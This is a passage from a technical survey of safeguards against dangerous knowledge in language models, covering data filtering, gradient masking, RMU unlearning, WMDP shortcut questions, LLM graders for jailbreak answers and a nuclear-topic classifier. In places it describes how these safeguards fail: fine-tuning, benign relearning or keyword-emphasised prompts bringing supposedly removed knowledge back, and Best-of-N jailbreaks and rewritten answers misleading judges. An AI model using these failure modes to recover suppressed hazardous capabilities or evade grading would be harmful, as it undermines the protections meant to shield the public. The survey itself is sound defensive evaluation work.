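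The token classifiers also filtered only slightly worse when Claude labeled whole sentences or documents and every token inherited that label. A developer may therefore be able to train a token filter on document labels, which are much easier to get from an LLM judge or an expert.

This experiment is more realistic than flipping labels at random, because a weak classifier makes systematic mistakes. But Rathi and Radford measured only the accuracy of the stronger classifiers here, not what a model learns from data those classifiers have filtered. The labels at the top of the chain also came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. Rathi and Radford note that such a gap in capability will be harder to find when the model being trained is itself among the most capable.

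### Selective gradient masking

Another approach is to train on the dangerous text but confine what the model learns from it to a part that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. It improves on gradient routing, a method that Cloud and others had proposed in 2024, and works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject. In the main experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units.
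2. When the model trains on flagged text, only the reserved part changes.
3. When it trains on text that is confidently labeled harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The method can tolerate missing labels because, once the reserved part has learned the target subject from flagged text, unflagged text on that subject also tends to change mainly the reserved part (step 4). Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each part of the network.

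The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The researchers left a random share of the Spanish stories unflagged. With ordinary filtering, the model learned a lot of Spanish even when the filter missed only a few stories. With gradient masking, the model's Spanish also improved as the share of unflagged stories grew, but much more slowly.

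When 20% of the Spanish text was unflagged, the model with 64 million parameters saw 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens. After its reserved part was deleted, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the second number divided by the first leakage, which here is 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unflagged, and it was lower in larger models. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition.

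Other experiments tried many combinations of missed Spanish and wrongly flagged English. Gradient masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most error rates, especially when the labels identified 40% to 80% of the Spanish. Filtering could match it only when the labels identified every Spanish story. But gradient masking left the model worse at English in most cases.

The second test used real labels with natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared gradient masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each subject, so a high figure is good for biology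 and bad for everything else:

| Method | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because those models spent the saved computation on more general text.

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also considerably weakened the model in medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues argue that it still offers the best trade-off, because during training it had the highest biology loss at any given level of performance on the neighboring subjects. A developer who mainly wants to protect those subjects might prefer the simple biology filter, which removed less of the biology knowledge but lowered performance on them by only 7%.

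These models were too small for tests such as WMDP, so the results only measure how well they predict text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to larger models and more relevant subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Each subject has its own removable module, so a developer can give different users different capabilities. In models with 800 million parameters, the method removed the target subjects far better than filtering when only part of the target text had labels. With full labels, it still closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, the labels were based on where each document was published, such as a section of a research archive. These labels only identify topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can separate hazardous virology from the rest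 of virology.

### How RMU uses a forget set

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. It uses a forget set $F$ and a retain set $R$. If $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal representation of a text $x$ at one layer, and $M_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original model's representation of the same text, RMU minimizes

$$\underset{x \in F}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\underset{x \in R}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

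The first term pushes the representation of every forget text toward the same random vector $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers can't process the text properly. The second keeps the representations of retain texts as they were, and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The formula treats the dangerous and harmless parts of a forget text the same way. Training is likely to degrade anything the model represents similarly to the forget texts, unless the retain set protects it.

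### Smaller and noisier forget sets

If RMU needed a complete list of hazardous documents, removing most of the forget set should make it fail. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that it doesn't. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with random subsets of the WMDP biology forget set:

| Share of the forget set used | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Accuracy on MMLU |
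|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% |

Even 1% of the documents was enough, although the model then had to go through them more than 70 times instead of once. Three selection methods more sophisticated than random choice were hardly better. Pal and colleagues also had an LLM extract the keywords from each subset. Running RMU on the keywords alone produced most of the effect.

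Damage to the wording of the texts also matters little. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid a random 30% of the tokens in every forget text, or had a model rewrite the texts. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 64% to 34% with the hidden tokens and to 31% with the rewrites, compared with 32% for clean texts. Hiding more than about 30% of the tokens made RMU noticeably less effective. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) used a different unlearning method and varied the share of factually correct statements in a forget set from 0% to 100%, and the results hardly changed.

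These experiments don't test the kind of error a bad judge would make, because every document in them was still about the right subject. A bad judge would leave some kinds of hazardous text out of the forget set and add harmless text on other subjects.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, came closer to this, though with invented authors instead of hazardous science. They taught a model facts about the authors and then tried to make it forget 20 of them. The first forget set contained only half of what the model had learned about each of the 20. The second also contained facts that the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to the right answer:

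| Facts | Before unlearning | Incomplete forget set | Incomplete forget set plus unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model forgot the omitted facts only about as much as it forgot facts about authors it wasn't asked to forget, so this forgetting was probably general damage. Adding unknown facts hardly helped the model forget the target facts but made the damage to everything else much worse.

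Two differences probably explain why an incomplete forget set worked for Pal and colleagues but not for Kim and colleagues. First, papers on virology share vocabulary and background, whereas an invented author's birthplace is unrelated to what she wrote. Second, RMU disrupts the model's representation of whatever resembles the forget texts, so a small sample of virology papers is enough. Kim and colleagues instead used gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting particular answers.

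If this explanation is right, RMU tolerates missing labels because it acts on the topic rather than the hazard. That would also fit Li and colleagues' original result, where the model lost much of its harmless knowledge of virology. Pal and colleagues report only overall MMLU scores for their small forget sets, which could hide such a loss.

### Tolerance or shallow removal

A small forget set might work so well because RMU removes knowledge efficiently, or because hiding knowledge is easy. The two look the same on a multiple-choice test. To separate them, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to recover the knowledge without teaching it again:

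1. They collected facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. They used RMU and two other methods to make a model forget all of them.
3. They retrained the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. They tested it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining had not included.

After retraining on some of the facts, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. This suggests that unlearning hadn't erased those facts, because retraining on other facts shouldn't bring them back if it had. The result held for all three methods, including on a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions.

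The figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses, but most of the knowledge was still in the model. If a model scored 65% on four-option questions before unlearning, recovering 88% of that score would bring it to 57%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would have recovered 32 of its original 40 points above chance, or 80%.

Models can sometimes recover forgotten content without training on data about the forgotten subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data tends to bring the content back. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasizing keywords in the prompt can be enough to recover it, and that methods which prevent this tend to damage the model too broadly. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearning mostly changes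 the dominant components of a model's representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper proposes targeting the minor components instead.

Several studies compared RMU with filtering by fine-tuning each model on the target subject until it predicted that subject as well as an unfiltered model. The next table shows how much fine-tuning this took, with RMU set to 1:

| Study | Target | Document filtering | Token filtering | Other method |
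|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.5 | 13 | – |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 6.5–7 | – | 7 (gradient masking) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 0.7 | 1.5 | 14 (suppression) |

The last row comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which applied RMU to an already filtered model. The 0.7 figure therefore means that RMU added only a little protection to the filter, not that it was better than filtering. *DETER*'s token filter had a much smaller advantage over document filtering than Rathi and Radford's did, although the largest models in the two studies differed in size and the filters removed different shares of the data.

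Glarou and Jaggi's own method filters the data and also interrupts training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical text. Before any fine-tuning, RMU had done more damage than this method to the model's performance on medical questions. Yet undoing RMU took about 150,000 tokens of medical text, compared with 2.09 million for their method. A low score right after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge is gone. (Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in training.)

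The relearning results support the second explanation, that a random 5% of the forget set can match the whole set because unlearning with either one mainly hides the knowledge. Hiding a subject requires only a rough indication of what it covers. Pal and colleagues also suspect that the benchmark is too easy because its documents repeat so much of the same material. In some of their tests, models that had unlearned from a small subset regained the knowledge faster during unrelated fine-tuning than models that had unlearned from the full set.

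So the coreset result doesn't show that a developer can manage with few labels. Filtering removes knowledge more thoroughly, but even a few missed documents matter. Gradient masking is the main exception, because it tolerated missing labels and resisted relearning about as well as a strict filter. It had an advantage over unlearning because it controlled, from the start of training, where the model stored the knowledge.

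### Random errors and real ones

The flipped labels and unflagged Spanish stories were chosen at random, while a real judge tends to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Suppose a dangerous subject has ten branches with 1,000 documents each, and a filter misses 10% of the documents:

| Errors | Documents left in nine branches | Documents left in the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 each | 100 |
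| Systematic | 0 each | 1,000 |

Recall is 90% in both cases, but when the errors are random, the model is trained on a small sample of all the material the filter should have removed, whereas systematic errors can let it learn one branch of that material as if there had been no filter.

Systematic errors should also be harder for the methods that tolerate missing labels. The network handles an unflagged Spanish story the same way as a flagged one because the two look alike, but a hazardous text that a judge misses may not resemble the flagged ones at all. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) similarly argues that the outcome of unlearning corrupted data depends on how much of the bad data the developer has found and how much the bad examples resemble one another. Methods designed for a complete list of the bad data can fail badly with a partial one, because the undiscovered examples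 end up in the retain set and training reinforces them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) had already described this problem.

Real errors could also do less harm than random ones. Randomly flipping labels lets through the most dangerous documents as often as the mildest. If a judge instead misses mostly borderline documents, and a model learns little that is dangerous from them, the lower recall may hardly matter.

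Two of the experiments, the Wikipedia test and the one with classifiers trained on weak labels, included systematic errors. But both covered ordinary subjects with plenty of text, where a wrong label means that somebody misjudged the topic. The hazardous documents that are hardest to label are clearly on topic but may or may not help an attacker, and experts disagree about those.

A more realistic experiment would change only the labels that experts disagree on, or hide one whole branch of the target subject from the classifier. Glarou and Jaggi list errors from missing a whole branch among the questions their work leaves open.

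## Automated judgments in tests of dangerous knowledge

After filtering or unlearning, a developer has to test whether the model still has the dangerous knowledge. The developer may use models to write, choose or screen the questions, and to grade free-text answers, though a program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing them with the key. Errors in the models' judgments often do little harm when the developer is only comparing two safeguards, but they matter much more when the developer wants to claim that a model lacks the knowledge.

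### Relative and absolute claims

"Safeguard A removes more knowledge than safeguard B" is a relative claim, and it resembles a ranking of search systems. "This model lacks the knowledge" is an absolute claim. Let $t$ be the share of questions whose answers the model really knows, $a$ the share of those for which it gets credit, and $b$ the share of the other questions for which it gets credit anyway. Its score is

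$$s = at + b(1-t) = b + (a-b)\,t$$

On a four-option test, $b$ is 25% if the model guesses at random, and higher if the wording of the options hints at the answer. With free text, $b$ is the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers. If two models take the same test, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for both, the difference between their scores is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (a-b)(t_1 - t_2)$$

Errors shrink the difference but can't reverse it as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. An absolute claim is about $t$ itself, and the developer must know $a$ and $b$ to work it out. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and a model scores 12%. If the grader also accepts 10% of wrong answers, the model knows 2.5% of the material. If the grader accepts only 2% of wrong answers, the model knows about 11%.

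Relative claims can also fail if $b$ differs between the two models, for example because one is better at guessing.

### Shortcut questions in WMDP

O'Brien and colleagues checked how many of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions a model can answer without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. They then gave three models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three models were right on 405 questions (31.81%), which the researchers set aside as shortcut questions. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

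The researchers scored their own models on both groups of questions. The strong filter had removed everything a keyword search flagged, and the weak filter had let some of it back in late in training.

| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| 868 remaining questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

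(The strong filter's results on the two groups imply 39.28% overall, slightly less than the published 39.91%.)

The test can't show which filter is better, because both gaps between them are smaller than their standard errors. Across all the questions, the strong filter seems to remove more knowledge, but the gap is 1.25 percentage points and its standard error is 1.9. On the remaining questions, the weak filter seems to remove more, but the gap is 0.8 points, or 7 questions out of 868, and its standard error is about 2.3 if we treat the two scores as independent. A paired test would be more sensitive because both models answered the same questions. Even then, a gap of 7 questions would be significant only if the two models had disagreed on no more than about ten.

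The results still show that filtering works when the shortcut questions are excluded. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scores 8.5 points higher than the strongly filtered one, a difference of nearly four standard errors. The strong filter also removed about the same share of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing on the full test (46%) as on the remaining questions (47%).

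The absolute claim is much less certain. The published figures imply that the three models that saw only the options would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the 868 remaining questions. If $b$ is 25%, the strongly filtered model's score of 34.68% means it knows about 13% of the answers. If $b$ is 33.5%, as it was for Llama 3.3, the same score means it knows about 2%. Testing the filtered model without the questions would give a better estimate of its $b$.

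Using a model to screen questions probably also removed some good ones. A model that knows biology can sometimes pick out the only true statement among four options without seeing the question. The strong filter on biology text lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions, almost three times as much as on the rest. It should have had little effect on them if they tested only sensitivity to wording, so many of them seem to test real knowledge.

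O'Brien and colleagues also used a version of the test that hides the options. The model rates the probability of each answer separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice. OpenAI's o3 identified 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, leaving 1,076. The strongly filtered model scored 24.44%, no better than chance, compared with 36.34% for the unfiltered model. This is better evidence that the knowledge is gone, but the format is also harder for models that still have it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full multiple-choice test and 46% on this one. In the formula, hiding the options lowers $b$ but probably lowers $a$ too.

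A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology. To rule this out, the researchers trained two models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after applying the keyword filter to them. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about 2 points, and the filtered model was still almost 10 points behind.

### When the filter and the test share a source

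Both filtering studies of 2025 took their filter's examples and their test questions from WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the biology forget set, which includes papers that the test questions were based on. For a second test, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from abstracts in the same set. Llama 3.3 70B helped to build the filter and to screen the test questions.

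At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on a model's answers to WMDP questions, then used WMDP to measure what the filtered models knew. A good score is therefore partly a result of using WMDP in both steps. The same problem arises when a search system contains the judge that scores it.

Suppose a filter's examples cover 60% of a dangerous subject, and the filter removes 95% of the text on that part and 30% of the text on the rest. A test written from the same examples would suggest that 95% of the material is gone, when the true figure is 69%. The test would still be fairly reliable for comparing two filters built from those examples, because both have the same advantage, but not for comparing one of them with a filter built from other examples.

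An independent test would need:

- questions from sources that the filter's developers haven't used, by authors who haven't seen the filter's keywords or examples;
- coverage of topics and kinds of text that are missing from those examples, such as practical advice that never appears in papers;
- people, or at least a different model, to screen the questions and grade the answers;
- questions that an unfiltered model of the same size can often answer, since otherwise there is nothing for the filter to reduce.

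The last condition is hard to meet together with the others. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems whose answers should not be on the internet, so it is more independent of any filter's examples. But Epoch AI notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. That model would probably score so low on the Virology Capabilities Test that filtering could make little difference.

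### Grading written answers about biology

Multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model can write a usable laboratory protocol. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a study from the research organization RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 LLMs write protocols for common laboratory techniques that could help someone make proxies for biological threats. An LLM then graded the protocols against experts' rubrics. The automated grader matched human experts in preliminary checks, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

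A later RAND report gives figures for the same test. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used 48 answers that three biologists with doctorates had graded, with between 1 and 22 criteria per answer. The table shows the average distance between each grader's score and the experts' mean, as a share of the scale:

| Grader | All criteria in one prompt | One criterion at a time |
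|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Three people without expertise | 0.187 | – |

GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts' judgments than the nonexperts did, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences between individual graders. Comparing each biologist with the other two would better test the parity that Persaud and colleagues reported.

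An average error of 0.12 matters little if upward and downward errors cancel, but if all the errors go upward, a model's average score is 12 points too high. That could make a model with almost no relevant knowledge look moderately capable. All 48 answers also came from one fairly weak model, Mistral-7B. Stronger models write more convincing wrong answers, so a grader might misjudge their answers more often.

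Dividing the grading task into parts doesn't always improve accuracy. Grading one criterion at a time reduced errors here for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not for GPT-4.1, and Dev and colleagues caution that such gains may be due to chance. On a different test, of harmful requests, having GPT-4.1 grade weighted subcriteria raised its average error from 0.098 to 0.235. Li, Xiong and colleagues had found that a structured judge agreed with experts much better than a plain one, but their structured judge also searched for evidence to check each point against, and the evidence may have mattered more than the structure.

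### Grading harmful and refused answers

Most studies of automated graders on hazardous answers come from tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some results are good. The error of 0.098 comes from 596 answers to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with each answer graded by three people. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compared 12 models using three prompts and concluded that LLM judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments. It didn't examine whether someone could deliberately mislead the judge.

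*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion about automated judgments of answers that jailbreaks produce. The researchers used five attack methods on four open-weight models and kept the answers that one automated judge had called harmful. People labeled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced sample of 2,746, four other automated judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

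The coin-flip result comes from a sample in which every answer had already misled one judge or was truly harmful. The sample left out the plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly, so the result doesn't apply to all answers. The human labels also measured whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work, which is what a test of knowledge has to measure.

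The study does show how grading errors can spoil a relative claim. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer most likely to be harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a share $b$ of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-b)^N$$

If the judge's false positive rate $b$ is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive is about 1% in 10 attempts and 63% in 1,000. An attack that makes more attempts will therefore look stronger even if it never obtains anything dangerous. One suggested correction is to multiply each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. The same problem would arise if a developer sampled many answers to a question and counted the model as knowledgeable if any of them passed.

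Judges can also mistake a model's willingness to help for knowledge. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on answers that agree to a harmful request but contain nothing useful. One judge gave these answers an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its prompt included an instruction to treat them as harmless. Another judge gave lower scores to answers that refused and then complied than to irrelevant answers.

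In a test of knowledge, even a correctly labeled refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. If refusals count as wrong answers, training a model to refuse more will look like removing its knowledge. The developer should count refusals separately or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers so that the correct label changed, and checked whether four LLM judges changed theirs. On FORTRESS, a test of misuse that threatens national security or public safety, the judges were right about the rewritten answers only 50% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 58% when the wording changed but the meaning didn't, and 83% when they graded unaltered answers repeatedly. Each test used only ten items, so a single judge who scored 50% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

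Validation studies should report how often the automated judge and people agree on individual answers, not only how many answers each called unsafe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-4o called 150 of 300 answers unsafe and people called 136 unsafe, and treats this as close agreement. But with these totals, GPT-4o and the people could have disagreed on as few as 14 answers or as many as 286.

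### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

One classifier shows how results on synthetic text can differ from results on real text. Anthropic developed it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA couldn't share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. NNSA staff checked that the scores matched the intended labels.

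The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Dangerous conversations are rare in real use, so most flags could be wrong even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is far too low for the synthetic test to detect. At that rate, if 100 conversations in a million were about building nuclear weapons, the classifier would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

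The classifier produced false positives when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that only discussed current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

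Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations, but its announcement gives error rates only for the synthetic prompts. The testers' prompts were deliberately concerning, so catching them is weak evidence that the classifier would catch disguised requests. To estimate how many dangerous conversations it misses, someone would have to review a sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

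### Where public biology tests stand

Models had largely mastered most public multiple-choice biology tests, including WMDP, by the time Epoch AI reviewed them in June 2025. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Epoch AI, a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because the tests leave out so much of the real work. This makes an easy test like WMDP more useful for checking a filter than for measuring the danger of a new model, as long as the filter wasn't built from the same papers as the test. But Epoch AI thinks many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, so a model could fail them and still solve practical problems.

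*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) found that many test items no longer distinguish between models. A harder group of items still does, and recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks.

Newer tests use longer tasks. Those in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) include writing code for laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments, both done by LLM agents. OpenAI's LifeSciBench, which covers ordinary research rather than dangerous knowledge, has 750 tasks with 19,020 grading criteria, or about 25 per task. Grading one model's answers once requires a separate decision on each criterion, so tests of this kind will probably depend on automated graders.

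LLMs' high scores on biology tests haven't yet led to clear success in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. About four of those who could use LLMs (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with about five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Today's models are also considerably more capable than those of mid-2025.

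## Checking automated labels against expert samples

Experts who read only the documents a filter removed can measure its precision, but to learn what it missed, they also have to read some of the documents it passed. Lawyers and medical researchers have long needed such checks, because their searches have to find nearly every relevant document. The measured recall can vary a lot with the choice of expert, though. In one large test, the same search had a recall of 95% by one set of expert labels and about 70% by another.

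### Reviews that have to find everything

NIST's *Overview* of the 2016 Total Recall track, a TREC evaluation of methods meant to get as close to 100% recall as practicable, gives US lawsuits and systematic reviews as reasons for running it. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents the other requests. In a systematic review, medical researchers screen abstracts to find every study of a treatment, since a missing trial could change the conclusion.

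Searchers are bad at estimating their own recall. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a 1985 study in which skilled paralegals searched for documents on 51 legal requests until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. They had actually found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of the documents they saw were relevant, but they couldn't tell from those documents how many others they had missed. A developer who reads only the removed documents likewise can't tell how many relevant ones were missed.

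Having people read everything doesn't guarantee high recall either. In another study that Grossman and Cormack discuss, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation, and their overlap was only 28%. A senior lawyer then settled their disagreements. The teams' recall was 77% and 84% when measured against the lawyer's decisions, but 49% and 53% when measured against the documents that the company had originally handed over. The same team had the higher recall both times, even though each team's recall was about 30 points lower by the second standard.

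In the TREC 2009 Legal track, the company H5 and a University of Waterloo team completed five machine-assisted reviews of 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. Their reviewers used computer searches and classifiers to choose what to read, and read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection per request. Recall averaged 76.7% and precision 84.7%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that these results were better than TREC's own reviewers would have achieved by reading everything.

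The comparison may favor the teams somewhat. They could appeal labels they disagreed with, and a senior lawyer's decision on each appeal became the final label. Wrong labels that no team appealed stayed in place. Cormack also worked on the Waterloo reviews.

The Total Recall track tested a more automatic method. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, report results for 34 topics in 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. The track's baseline program submitted one document at a time, received the official label at once, and used it to choose the next. Three other assessors also judged a sample of 50 documents per topic, which gave several estimates of the program's recall at the point where it would have stopped:

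| Labels used to measure recall | Recall |
|---|---|
| Official labels | 94.5% |
| Majority of three other assessors | 88.3% |
| Each of the three alone | 73.3%, 71.7%, 69.9% |

The program learned from the official labels, so it should score best against them. But Grossman and colleagues note that a few false positives in the reference labels can also make recall look much too low. Suppose 1,000 of the emails are relevant and a program returns exactly those. If an assessor wrongly marks 0.15% of the other 289,000 as relevant, the program appears to have missed about 430 emails, and its measured recall falls to 70%. A majority vote removes many of these mistakes, which fits the rise to 88.3%.

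The track also checked whether the program missed particular kinds of document. By the official labels, recall was 96.7% for documents that the assessors considered important. It averaged 94.6% across 348 subtopics, almost the same as for whole topics. This is some evidence against the worst kind of systematic error, in which a filter misses a whole branch of a subject. However, the program had a person's label for every document it submitted, which a filter for training data can't have.

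### Sampling the passed documents

Lawyers estimate the share of relevant documents in the discarded pile, which they call elusion, by reading a random sample of the pile. A developer can do the same with the documents a filter passed.

Suppose experts read 3,000 random passed documents and find no target. If the true share of targets in the pile is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ documents is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

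$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 documents, the limit is 0.1%. The keyword filter in the *Deep Ignorance* study passed about 375 million documents, and even 0.1% of those is 375,000.

Whether 375,000 missed documents would be a serious failure depends on how many targets the filter caught. If it removed $R$ true targets, its recall could be as low as $R/(R + 375{,}000)$:

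| True targets among the removed documents | Lowest recall consistent with the sample |
|---|---|
| 3.9 million | 91% |
| 375,000 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 10% |

The first row assumes that 11.4% of the removed documents were targets, the share that Llama 3.3 70B found in the flagged web pages it labeled. With that broad definition of a target, finding none in a sample of 3,000 would be good evidence of high recall. If the developer cares about a much narrower set of truly dangerous texts, as in the last row, the same result is consistent with a filter that misses 90% of them.

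A larger sample lowers the limit only in proportion to its size. To bring 375,000 down to 375, experts would have to read 3 million documents without finding a target. Even 3,000 documents could take more than two working years at the 1.47 hours per item that *SciHazard*'s annotators needed, though they would take only about 25 hours at the TREC-8 rate of half a minute each.

### Stratified sampling for rare targets

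When targets are rare, a random sample consists mostly of obviously harmless documents. A stratified sample divides the documents into groups, or strata, and takes a larger share from the groups where targets are more likely. Each target found is then weighted by the size of its stratum divided by the number of documents sampled from that stratum.

The *Deep Ignorance* keyword filter flagged documents with at least two of its terms, so passed documents with exactly one term are an obvious group to examine. Suppose there are 15 million of these and 360 million with none, and experts read 1,500 from each group:

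| Passed documents | Read | Targets found | Estimated targets | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million with one term | 1,500 | 6 | 60,000 | about 118,000 |
| 360 million with no terms | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 720,000 |

If there are 60,000 targets, all in the first group, a simple random sample of 3,000 would have a 62% chance of containing none. The stratified sample contains several, which the experts can read to learn why the filter passed them.

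But the upper limit for the large group is now 720,000, almost twice the limit for the whole pile when a random sample of 3,000 documents contains no targets. Stratifying helps most when the developer has guessed correctly where the missed targets are, and it does little to rule out targets in unexpected places.

The weights also magnify mistakes. Each document read from the large group represents 240,000 others, so one harmless document that an expert wrongly calls a target adds 240,000 to the estimate. The Total Recall estimates came from a sample of this kind, which may partly explain why they varied so much between assessors.

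### Prediction-powered inference

Experts can label a few thousand documents accurately, while a model can label all of them with errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two to estimate quantities such as the share of a corpus that is hazardous. The method has two steps:

1. Average the model's labels over the whole corpus.
2. Have experts label a random sample, and add the average difference between the experts' labels and the model's.

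With $f(x)$ for the model's label (1 for a target, 0 otherwise), $y$ for the expert's, $N$ documents in the corpus and $n$ in the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

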